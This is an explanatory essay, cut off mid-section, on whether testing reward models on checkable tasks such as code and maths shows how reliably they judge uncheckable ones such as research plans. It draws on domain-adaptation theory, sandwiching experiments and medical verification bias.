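# Whether testing reward models on checkable tasks tells us how they judge uncheckable ones

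## What is a reward model, and how is one tested against hidden answers?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people would judge better. Developers use it in place of human judgement when they train language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Training a language model by trial and error requires judging far more answers than any team of people could read, so developers collect human judgements on a sample of answers, fit the reward model to those judgements, and use it to score the rest. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

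Reward models make mistakes, and counting them requires an independent way to tell which answer was right. Researchers call this correct verdict ground truth. It is easy to get for a computer program, because you can run it and check the result. It is mostly hard to get for advice, essays or plans, but developers use reward models for those too. This raises the question of how much developers can learn about a reward model's judgments on such tasks by testing it on checkable ones.

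### How a reward model learns, and what its score means

Most reward models learn from pairs. For each prompt $x$ a person, or sometimes an automatic procedure, compares two answers and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The standard recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out alongside a benchmark for reward models, rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$. The predicted probability that a person chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

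$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Suppose the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 1.0. The model then predicts that people would pick the first answer with probability $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty on each pair, $\log(1+e^{r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})})$. The penalty here is 0.31 if people chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, training changes the scores more, raising the second answer's score relative to the first's.

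The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, and adding a constant to all the scores for a given prompt changes none of the predictions. A score of 2.0 therefore only places an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, much as a chess rating places a player relative to other players, so both answers in a pair may be terrible even if one scores higher.

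Instead of training a reward model, some developers prompt an ordinary large language model (LLM) to do the grading. The same doubts apply to these LLM judges.

A reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's answers and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy. Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model may end up scoring answers quite unlike the ones it was trained on.

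The usual measure of a reward model's quality is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Malik and colleagues made the task harder for most of their benchmark by hiding one right answer among three wrong ones, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. The top model in their table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 out of 100, but the average hides large differences even among tasks with known answers. The model scored 66.3 on following precise instructions ("answer without the letter u"), 77.6 on mathematics and 98.4 on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones.

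### Degrees of checkability

A checker is any procedure for establishing the ground truth. Some tasks have a checker that is easy to run, some have one that is hard to run, and some have one whose result arrives too late to be useful. For other tasks, it's hard to see what a checker would check.

Unit tests, small programs that call a function on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, can check in seconds whether a short Python function sorts a list correctly. Other answers are harder to check and need an expert with enough time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used comprehension questions on stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The answers were in the text, but participants with only five minutes per question got 49% right, compared with a published figure of 93.5%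 for people without the time limit.

Some outcomes are harder to check because they arrive years later. Whether the treatment in a medical research plan will help patients is a matter of fact, but nobody knows the answer when someone has to score the plan. The hardest cases are questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a funder should prefer a small advance on a common disease to a large one on a rare disease. People who agree on every relevant fact can still rank those two differently.

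A domain is checkable if a trusted checker exists for it and uncheckable otherwise, so which domains qualify depends on the budget for checking. A single answer can also contain both checkable and uncheckable parts. For example, a research plan may include a sample-size calculation that anyone can verify, a prediction that can't be tested for five years, and a claim about what is worth studying.

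Some training systems already sort their tasks this way. The one in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses exact matching for problems with a fixed answer, runs code against test cases, and uses learned reward models for answers that can take many forms. Others use one reward model for both kinds of task. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) replaced half of a set of mathematics prompts with open-ended chat prompts and scored them all with the same reward model. Its main runs used the Skywork model that tops the *RewardBench 2* table.

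### Three sources of ground truth

In a hidden-answer test, experimenters keep the ground truth from the reward model and its trainers, then use it to grade the reward model. They can get that ground truth in three ways.

The most direct test is to withhold a real checker from the reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took five benchmarks with automatic grading, including MBPP-Plus, a set of Python problems with unit tests. They drew up to 500 problems from each benchmark, had four language models answer every problem 32 times, and graded the answers with the benchmark's own checker. They generally discarded problems on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. From the rest they drew pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and counted how often each reward model or LLM judge favoured the correct one. On the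 Python problems, the best of the 15 entries scored 74%, and several scored close to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. A deliberately naive baseline that judged by length scored 31%. Claude 3.5 had the highest score on mathematics, 86%, but scored only 54% on the Python problems. These figures are for 2024 models and are now out of date, but the design is still the cleanest available.

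Such a test measures how often a reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one when both come from a policy working normally. It leaves out every task without a checker and anything the checker ignores, which is a lot for code. *BigCodeArena* (2025) accepts that execution-based benchmarks may serve as a proxy for reward but argues that they miss much of what matters in real-world programming.

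Another method is to plant flaws in the answers. For part of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues instructed language models to slip subtle factual errors into their answers. For another part, they had models answer a slightly reworded question, so that the answer would miss the point of the original. An experimenter who plants an error needs no checker to find it, and can plant one in an essay as easily as in a program. Frick and colleagues avoided the method because they suspected that forced errors look different from the ones models make unprompted.

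The remaining option is to use a gold judge, a strong model whose verdicts the experimenters treat as the truth during the experiment. The factual-error questions in *RewardBench 2* partly work this way. Two language models judged each answer independently, and the researchers kept a label only if the two agreed, then spot-checked the results. So a single benchmark question can combine a planted flaw with a gold judge's label.

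A gold-judge test measures how closely a reward model's judgments match those of a stronger model, the gold judge. It can be run on any task and on more answers than a panel of experts could grade. But it doesn't detect the gold judge's own errors. If both models overrate long, confident answers, for example, the test counts their shared mistake as accuracy.

### Where the design comes from

Researchers tested reward models against hidden answers before modern chatbots existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games, and hid each task's built-in score from the learning program. On most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the goal, then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one that looked better. The researchers trained a reward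 model on those comparisons and used its predicted rewards to train the policy. They could see the true score and plotted how it changed during training.

In many of these environments, an episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies. An early ending would show that something went wrong, so the researchers removed early endings to keep the answers hidden.

With 700 human comparisons, the policies did nearly as well on all the robot tasks as policies trained on the true score with ordinary reinforcement learning. The human-feedback results come from only one run per task, so small differences mean little. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert, but on the driving game Enduro it beat the policy trained on the true score, apparently because the contractors rewarded partial progress towards overtaking. The hidden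 score also let the team measure failures. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

In some runs, a program replaced the contractors and answered every comparison according to the hidden score. This program was a forerunner of the gold judge, but unlike the gold judge's answers, its answers were guaranteed to be correct.

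Then the team turned to behaviours with no score. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, and the evidence of success is a video. They acknowledged that they could evaluate a policy quantitatively when the reward function was known but only qualitatively when it wasn't, and that the second case is where the method would be useful. They kept the settings from the scored tasks. So they were already making the inference from tasks with a hidden answer to tasks with none, although this was an easy case because anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its foot.

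In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching for cases where the people giving feedback can't tell whether an answer is good. Bowman and colleagues tried a version of it the following year. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The first group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts, whose knowledge serves as the hidden answer, only grade the result at the end.

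Bowman and colleagues tested people and a model on specialised exam questions called MMLU and on the timed reading questions. People alone got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the reading questions right. The model alone got 57% and 59%, or 66% and 67% when a reward model picked the best of 20 lines of reasoning. People who could chat with the model got 75% and 77%, well below the published estimates of 90% and 93.5% for experts. The participants were also overconfident. When their pooled answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

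The researchers acknowledged that this was a relaxed form of the protocol. Existing answer keys replaced live experts, nobody trained the model on what the participants found out, and the participants saw the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a model on unsolved problems could not do. Each task also had only four participants, after the researchers excluded one from each group who did too well unaided to count as a non-expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to software, with a user who can neither fully specify nor reliably verify the program they want, a strong coding model, and an expert evaluator who takes no part in generating the program.

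Researchers hope to use sandwiching to find supervision methods reliable enough to eventually work without experts. Confidence in a method would then rest on the earlier rounds in which experts took part.

### From code to research plans

Suppose a team wants a reward model for an AI research assistant. They test one on code, as Frick and colleagues did, by giving it pairs of programs, one that passes its unit tests and one that fails, without the test results. Say it picks the passing program in 90 of 100 pairs (an invented figure). Encouraged by this result, the team uses it to score research plans.

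In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the initial policy as the grader. For each research goal, the grader had a list of ten requirements, which another model had extracted from a published paper, and seven general guidelines such as "no overlooked flaws". A plan's score was essentially the share of requirements it met without breaching a guideline. In early experiments, training made the plans much longer, partly because a longer plan is more likely to touch on more requirements, and the team had to impose a length limit.

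They write that the ideal test of a plan is to carry it out, which is slow and expensive in machine learning and often infeasible in medicine. They argue that the grader's scores can be imperfect as long as better plans tend to score higher. For a program, unit tests would show whether this holds. For the machine-learning plans, the team had experts spend 225 hours on comparisons, and the experts preferred the trained policy's plans for 70% of the goals. This is real evidence, but only of how the plans look to experts before anyone has run the experiments. For the medical plans, a jury of leading language models served as a gold judge.

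Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses, ranks its own proposals in a tournament and gives them chess-style ratings. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system used more computing time. A rising rating means that later proposals beat earlier ones in the system's own comparisons. The researchers also tested proposals from three biomedical projects in the laboratory, but most proposals in such a tournament will never get that kind of check.

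The imaginary team is in the same position. Nobody will carry out the plans its reward model ranks low, so nobody will find out how many of them were better than the ones it ranked highest. If the team still expects about one mistake in ten, it is relying on the representativeness assumption, which is that we can estimate a reward model's error rate on untested tasks from its error rate on tested ones.

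## What must be true for a test result to carry over?

Written out, the imaginary team's reasoning runs like this:

1. The reward model preferred the better program in 90 of the 100 pairs that the team tested.
2. Those pairs are a fair sample of the pairs of programs the reward model will meet, so its error rate on programs is about 10%.
3. Its error rate on research plans is about the same as its error rate on programs.

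Conclusion: it prefers the worse research plan about 10% of the time.

The team observed the count of 90 directly, and extending the result from 100 pairs to programs in general is ordinary sampling inference. If the team drew its pairs at random, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, and testing 10,000 pairs would cut it to about 0.6. Extending the result from programs to plans relies on the representativeness assumption, which testing more programs does not support.

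The team needs to know how the error rate on plans relates to the error rate on programs. Equality is the simplest relation, but others would work too. If reward models reliably made twice as many mistakes on plans as on programs, the team could double the rate it measured on programs to get the rate on plans.

### Different inputs, different standards

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) defines a domain as a distribution of inputs and a rule that labels them. In a reward model test, an input is a prompt with two answers, and the label marks the better answer. Two domains can therefore differ in their inputs, their labelling rule or both (*PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, 2015).

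Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to work for a new user. The new user may agree with the group about what counts as spam but receive quite different email, so only the inputs have changed. Or the user may get much the same email but want to keep the special offers that everyone else deletes, in which case the rule for what counts as spam has changed.

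Both the inputs and the rule can change for a reward model. The inputs change because research plans are longer than most test programs and go wrong in different ways. To see how the rule can change, suppose a reward model has learned to favour answers that commit to one definite result. This works well on mathematics problems with an answer key, because a hedged answer rarely matches the key. But when the task is to forecast how well a drug will work, the better answer may give a range.

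If only the inputs have changed, the team can give more weight to the tested pairs that resemble the target domain, as long as the test included some pairs of every kind found there. If the rule for labeling pairs has changed, reweighting doesn't help, because the labels on the tested pairs follow the wrong rule.

### A reward model that detects only visible errors

Imagine a reward model that can detect only visible errors, such as a missing bracket or two paragraphs that contradict each other. When a visible error settles which of two answers is better, the model always picks correctly. On every other pair it guesses. If visible errors settle a share $q$ of the pairs, the model's accuracy is

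$$q + \frac{1-q}{2}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.9 for programs. Out of 1,000 pairs, the model gets 900 right by detecting errors and about 50 of the remaining 100 right by luck, so it scores 95%. If $q$ is 0.06 for research plans, it gets 60 right by detecting errors and about 470 by luck, so it scores 53%. The model and the standard for a good answer are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because the mix of pairs does.

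A tester couldn't detect this from the 95% score alone, because a reward model that tracked quality but misjudged one pair in twenty would score the same. The tester could still tell the two models apart by checking which pairs each gets wrong. The visible-error detector makes all of its mistakes on the 100 pairs without a visible error, where it is right only half the time. There is no reason to expect the other model to do so badly on those pairs.

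This check gets harder as $q$ rises. At $q = 0.99$, only 10 pairs in 1,000 lack a visible error, which is too few to learn much from. At $q = 1$, there are none, so the visible-error detector matches a perfect judge of quality on every pair in the domain, and no test on that domain can distinguish the two, however many pairs it includes.

Real reward models surely respond to more than one thing, but some measured accuracies look a bit like this. For example, Frick and colleagues found scores near 50% on Python problems.

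In the toy model, the reward model can also do worse than guessing if the rule changes. Suppose that careful researchers list the weaknesses of their own plans, and that the reward model treats each listed weakness as an error. If it picks the wrong plan in a share $w$ of the pairs it decides on visible errors, its accuracy is $q(1-w) + (1-q)/2$. With $q = 0.9$ and $w = 0.6$, its accuracy is 41%.

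### A limit on how much worse things can get

Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in a new domain. Call the tested domain the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. Let $h$ be the rule under test, here the reward model's verdicts on pairs, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of rules that $h$ comes from, for example everything that a given neural network could compute. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the result is

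$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The left side is the error rate in the target domain, which the team wants to know. The first term on the right is the error rate in the source domain, which the test measures.

The middle term is half of a distance between the source inputs and the target inputs. Any two rules in the class disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and the term equals the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of rules. Computing it requires inputs from both domains but no labels, because it compares rules only with each other.

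The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves on the two domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right].$$

$\lambda$ is small if one rule judges both programs and plans well, and large if every rule that works for programs fails for plans.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves this lowest combined error. On the target, the reward model can be wrong only where it disagrees with $h^*$ or where $h^*$ is wrong. The reward model's rate of disagreement with $h^*$ is higher on the target than on the source by at most half the distance. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The reward model's target error is therefore at most its source error plus half the distance plus $\lambda$, the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on both domains.

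Suppose the class in the toy model contains just two rules, the visible-error detector (with its coin tosses fixed in advance) and a perfect judge. They disagree on 5% of program pairs and 47% of plan pairs, so half the distance is 0.42. The perfect judge makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\lambda$ is zero. The limit is $0.05 + 0.42 + 0 = 0.47$, which is exactly the detector's error rate on plans. A team with unlabelled plans could have run both rules on them, seen the disagreement rate rise from 5% on programs to 47% on plans, and concluded that at least one of the rules judged plans poorly, without knowing which.

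Suppose instead that good research plans follow a third standard that neither rule captures. The disagreement rates would not change, but $\lambda$ would grow. We can't detect this from unlabelled plans, because $\lambda$ includes the best rule's error on the target, and measuring that error requires labels. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, we can't assume any relationship between the two labelling rules, and that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to rely on the source.

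They reasonably left $\lambda$ out of their own experiments. The task was to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of five types of product, with star ratings as the labels. Words of praise mean much the same in a review of a book as in a review of a deep fryer, so a single rule probably works for both. An approximate version of the distance was informative, since classifiers trained on product types further from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. The numerical limits on error were useless, though. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of guessing.

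For programs and research plans the limit would be useless too. A large neural network can probably represent two rules that agree on every program and disagree on every plan. Half the distance is then close to 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate on plans is at most about 100%. The reward model may still judge plans well, but any reason to expect that has to come from knowing something more specific about the reward model or the tasks.

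*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) sets out theorems showing that neither condition alone guarantees success for methods that learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Even when the same labelling rule holds in both domains, if only $\lambda$ or only the distance is small, there are examples in which the learned rule is likely to be wrong more than half the time.

### Why more data about the inputs doesn't help

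A cleverer method of using the unlabelled plans would still need assumptions about how the target domain differs from the source. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers an experimenter who knows everything about the source domain, including its labels, and everything about the target domain except its labels. It proves that even this experimenter can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if their assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible labelling rule there.

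In one of their examples, adapted here with invented numbers, two reasonable assumptions lead to different conclusions from the same data. A grader approves any answer that contains a worked example and rejects the rest. In the source domain, half of all answers are good, and 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones contain a worked example, so the grader is right 80% of the time. In the target domain, nobody knows which answers are good, but anyone can see that 36% of all answers contain a worked example.

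Suppose first that a worked example is as good a sign of quality in the target domain as in the source domain. In the source domain, 75% of answers with an example were good, and 87.5% of answers without one were bad. If these rates hold for 100 target answers, the grader is right about 27 of the 36 that have an example and 56 of the 64 that don't, for an accuracy of 83%.

Alternatively, suppose that good and bad answers each contain worked examples as often as before, but the share of good answers has changed. If 36% of all answers contain one, then only 10% of answers must be good. Out of every 100 answers, the grader approves 9 of the 10 good ones and rejects 63 of the 90 bad ones, so it judges 72% of the answers correctly.

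So the grader has got either slightly better or noticeably worse, and we can't find out which by counting more worked examples. If neither assumption holds, its accuracy could be almost anything. Garg and colleagues propose estimating accuracy from a classifier's own confidence. This method does well on many real datasets, but they point out that it too must fail on some kinds of shift.

Despite this result, a reward model's accuracy on unlabelled tasks can still be estimated, but every estimate depends on an assumption, stated or not, about how those tasks differ from the labelled ones.

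### What doctors do about missing answers

Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. To find out how well a scan detects cancer, they need to know which patients have cancer, and that takes a biopsy. Doctors mostly perform biopsies on patients whose scans look abnormal. If researchers calculate the scan's accuracy from biopsied patients alone, they get a distorted figure, a problem they call verification bias.

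Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, but 40 of them also have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

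Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that uses the biopsied patients to estimate how many of the others with the same scan result had cancer. If 50 of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, then about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans did. If 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, then about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans did. So the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

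Corrections to real data can be large too. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom also had the more invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Among those 471, the scan detected 97.5% of heart disease cases, but the corrected figure was 82%. The correction raised the share of healthy patients correctly cleared by the scan from 14% to 59%.

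The correction assumes that among patients with the same scan result, the choice of whom to verify was unrelated to who was ill. It also requires some verified patients in each group, and when there are few, a single patient can change the result substantially. In the example with 500 patients, Cronin and Vickers show that finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected figure from 77% to 87%.

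If nobody with a normal scan has a biopsy, the correction would have to divide zero cancers by zero patients. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, calls this extreme verification bias and notes that the usual accuracy figures then can't be estimated. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that this sometimes happens because verification is impossible. When doctors use a scan to look for cancer that has spread, they can biopsy a spot that lights up, but if nothing lights up, they don't know where to take a sample.

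Reward models have the same problem on uncheckable tasks. If experimenters had carried out a random 2% of research plans to check the model's judgments, they could roughly estimate its error rate on the rest. If they have carried out none, they can't measure that error rate by testing the model on more programs, just as doctors can't measure how often a scan misses disease by performing more biopsies on patients with abnormal scans.

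If 40% of a reward model's work is on checkable tasks, and it is right about 90% of those, its overall accuracy must be between 36% (if it is wrong about everything else) and 96% (if it is right about everything else). Neither extreme is likely, but choosing a figure in between requires an assumption about how accurate it is on the unchecked 60%.

Unverified cases affect comparisons between two tests less than they affect estimates of each test's accuracy. In a hypothetical study of two lung scans that Broemeling describes, every patient has a biopsy unless both scans are negative. Nobody knows how many cancers both scans missed, or therefore what share of cancers either scan catches. But one scan caught 26 cancers and the other 23, so the ratio of their detection rates is 26 to 23 however many cancers both missed. Similarly, a team could carry out every plan that at least one of two reward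 models approved. It could then learn which model finds more good plans, without learning how many good plans both had rejected.

When the best check isn't available for every case, researchers sometimes use a different one for the rest, but the results shouldn't be pooled. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple physical test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test got an X-ray, while most of those who passed only got a telephone call a week or so later. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. However, 181 of the patients who passed had been X-rayed anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the figures, the chance that a patient who passed had no fracture fell below the 97% that would have made the test useful. They recommend reporting results separately for each kind of check. In reward-model research, Goel and colleagues also used two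 kinds of check. They had experts compare machine-learning plans but relied on a jury of language models for medical ones. Agreement with the experts and agreement with the jury are different measurements, so they shouldn't be averaged.

### Five domains are five observations

Suppose a team tests a reward model on 500 prompts in each of five checkable domains, and the model averages 90%. With 2,500 prompts, the usual margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, but that margin applies only to new prompts from the same five domains. For predicting how the model would do in a sixth domain, the team has just five observations, one per domain, because prompts within a domain share whatever makes that domain easy or hard for the model.

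Suppose the five scores were 95%, 92%, 90%, 88% and 85%. If the domains were random draws from a population with roughly bell-shaped scores, a standard calculation would put the score on a sixth domain between about 78% and 100%. Testing another 5,000 prompts per domain would barely narrow this range. Actual spreads can be much wider. The best model's scores in the *RewardBench 2* table spanned more than 30 points.

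Theoretical work on learning from several domains also separates the number of domains from the number of examples in each. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) gives a limit on the error in unseen domains that includes two sources of uncertainty. One shrinks with more domains and the other with more examples per domain, so collecting more examples from the same domains reduces only the second. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) adds that a few training domains can be enough if they differ sufficiently from each other, but that each needs a minimum number of samples however many domains there are. These results are about training a model, and testing one is a simpler problem, but the same distinction applies. With a fixed testing budget, a team that wants to know about new domains should usually add domains, preferably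 dissimilar ones, once it has a decent estimate for each domain it already tests.

What if the reward model does well on all five? In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, and with no other information, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

If a team counts a score above 80% as a success and has seen success in all five domains tested, it might put the chance of success in a sixth at 6/7, or about 86%, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

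Laplace's rule depends on the trials being exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The sixth domain must be one that could just as well have been among the first five. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) relies on a similar condition, since its question is how many *randomly sampled* domains a learner needs. But the team chose its five domains because they have checkers, rather than at random, and the domain it cares about has none. If how well reward models do is at all related to whether a domain has a checker, the six domains aren't exchangeable and Laplace's rule doesn't apply.

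Laplace's rule still works for a sixth checkable domain. But if the team considers uncheckable domains separately, it has no trials to count, so the rule gives 1/2, which is the assumption it starts from.

### Doesn't all induction work like this?

This argument might seem to rule out too much. All reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the two are alike in the relevant way, and the observed cases alone can't prove it. A drug trial, for example, can't test the patients who will take the drug next year. If relying on an unproven assumption were enough to reject an inference, we'd have to reject nearly everything we believe about the future, including the belief that a reward model that did well on last month's Python problems will do well on next month's.

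I̶t̶ is a fair reply to anyone who claims that tests on checkable tasks tell us nothing.

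## How do checkable tasks differ from uncheckable ones?

The reply is weaker against someone who accepts that results carry over from one month's Python problems to the next but doubts that they carry over from programs to research plans. A reward model could easily respond to the differences between programs and plans. In typical tests, each problem has a right answer, the answers are short, any errors are in the text itself, right and wrong answers come in similar numbers, and the reward model's training data contains plenty of similar problems. Often none of this is true for research plans.

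### What tests have and research plans often lack

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an extreme case of short answers. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, but *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a model only has to submit a small Python function that returns the answer, often a single whole number. This makes grading easy, but it also lets a reward model that can solve the problem pick the right response without reading the argument, by favouring whichever response gives the same number as its own solution. A faulty argument that happens to reach the right number would also count as right.

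*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, argues that mathematics contests with whole-number answers usually call for quite different skills from contests with longer answers. Longer answers also need a different kind of grading. In the second batch of First Proof, a test of AI systems on ten hard mathematics problems, human referees graded each solution on a scale from flawless to rejected, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. When a solution needed revision, they also recorded whether this was because of a mathematical mistake or poor citation.

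The second difference is where the errors are. A bug in a short program is in its text, but a plan to test a drug in mice can read well and still fail because the drug never reaches the brain. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what LLM judges could see on seven benchmarks and found that what a judge could see mattered more than which of three judges they used. On instruction-following and question-answering tasks, answers ended up worse than they began when a system revised them using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material they had to respect. With a research plan, some of the missing material is the result of an experiment nobody has run, so no one can show it to the judge.

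Judges also miss errors that are visible in the text. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested how seven LLM judges responded to edits. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit preserved the meaning, but only 0.319 for changing it when a small edit altered the meaning. They were especially likely to miss edits that made a claim more certain, such as changing "may reduce" to "reduces" (an invented example). In a research plan, a change that small could determine whether the claim is true.

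The balance of right and wrong answers matters most when a team uses a reward model to select answers. Suppose a reward model accepts 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. If 500 of 1,000 plans are good, it accepts 450 good plans and 50 bad ones, so 90% of the accepted plans are good. If only 10 of the 1,000 are good, it accepts 9 good plans and 99 bad ones, so only about 8% of the accepted plans are good. Its pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases, because every pair contains one better answer and one worse one. Test designers have good reasons to avoid problems with very few right or very few wrong answers, as Frick and colleagues did, but a team using the score should also know how common good answers are in its own use.

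Tests also contain only questions that have an answer. When the better of two plans depends on what a funder values, a reward model still gives each plan a score, and the scores don't show whether one plan is simply wrong or the choice depends on the funder's values. In such cases, the labelling rule may change along with the inputs.

Finally, programming problems and their solutions are all over the internet, while few research plans come with a record of how they turned out. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the models it tested, from three developers, could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text word for word for at least some tasks. A reward model built from such a language model might score the right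 fix higher because it resembles one in its training data, which can't happen with a plan no one has carried out.

### Experiments, proofs and "thinking about it"

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is about research on getting AI systems to behave as intended. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a single number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text. In most of science, the questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was useful or what its results mean, but researchers can test ideas against data or check the mathematics, and over time they have reached a lot of agreement.

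Carlsmith calls the remaining work conceptual research, and gives philosophy, futurism and some political debate as examples. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, without seeing the answer afterwards. The category depends on how people can check the work, so it excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual advance whose predictions physicists could test. Forecasts count as conceptual research because the answer comes too late for the person judging them.

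By that standard, many research plans are checkable in one setting and uncheckable in another. A laboratory can check a plan for a machine-learning experiment by running it, but a reward model that must score the plan beforehand has to predict how the experiment would turn out.

Carlsmith cites wide and long-lasting disagreement about conceptual work as evidence that it is harder to evaluate. He admits that this isn't decisive. Philosophers who disagree about the answers often agree on which papers are good, and he finds current AI systems decent at philosophy. So automating conceptual work might be no harder than automating experiments.

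For a reward model, though, people's agreement about quality helps only if their judgements are accurate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Collecting more opinions averages out random mistakes, but if most people make the same mistake, a reward model that repeats it would be scored as accurate, as it is when it shares a gold judge's errors.

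### Taking away the conveniences

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed some of these conveniences and measured the effect. They studied methods for getting true verdicts from a language model when people can't supply reliable labels. Easy-to-hard methods train on easy, labelled tasks in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Unsupervised methods use no labels and search for a set of verdicts that fit together.

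Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that one unsupervised method was competitive with training on human labels on tasks involving common misconceptions, school mathematics and judgements of helpfulness. But Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets for such methods are often idealised in three ways: nothing in the text stands out to the model more than truth does, the training examples contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and every item has a definite answer.

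They used two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B, without the extra training that makes a chatbot, and had them judge claims without any written reasoning. The methods were of two types:

- *Prompting* asks the model whether a claim is true and compares the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies. One version adds examples to the prompt, labelled by the model itself over several rounds.
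- *Probing* feeds the claim to the model and reads the numbers inside the network. A probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a truth score.

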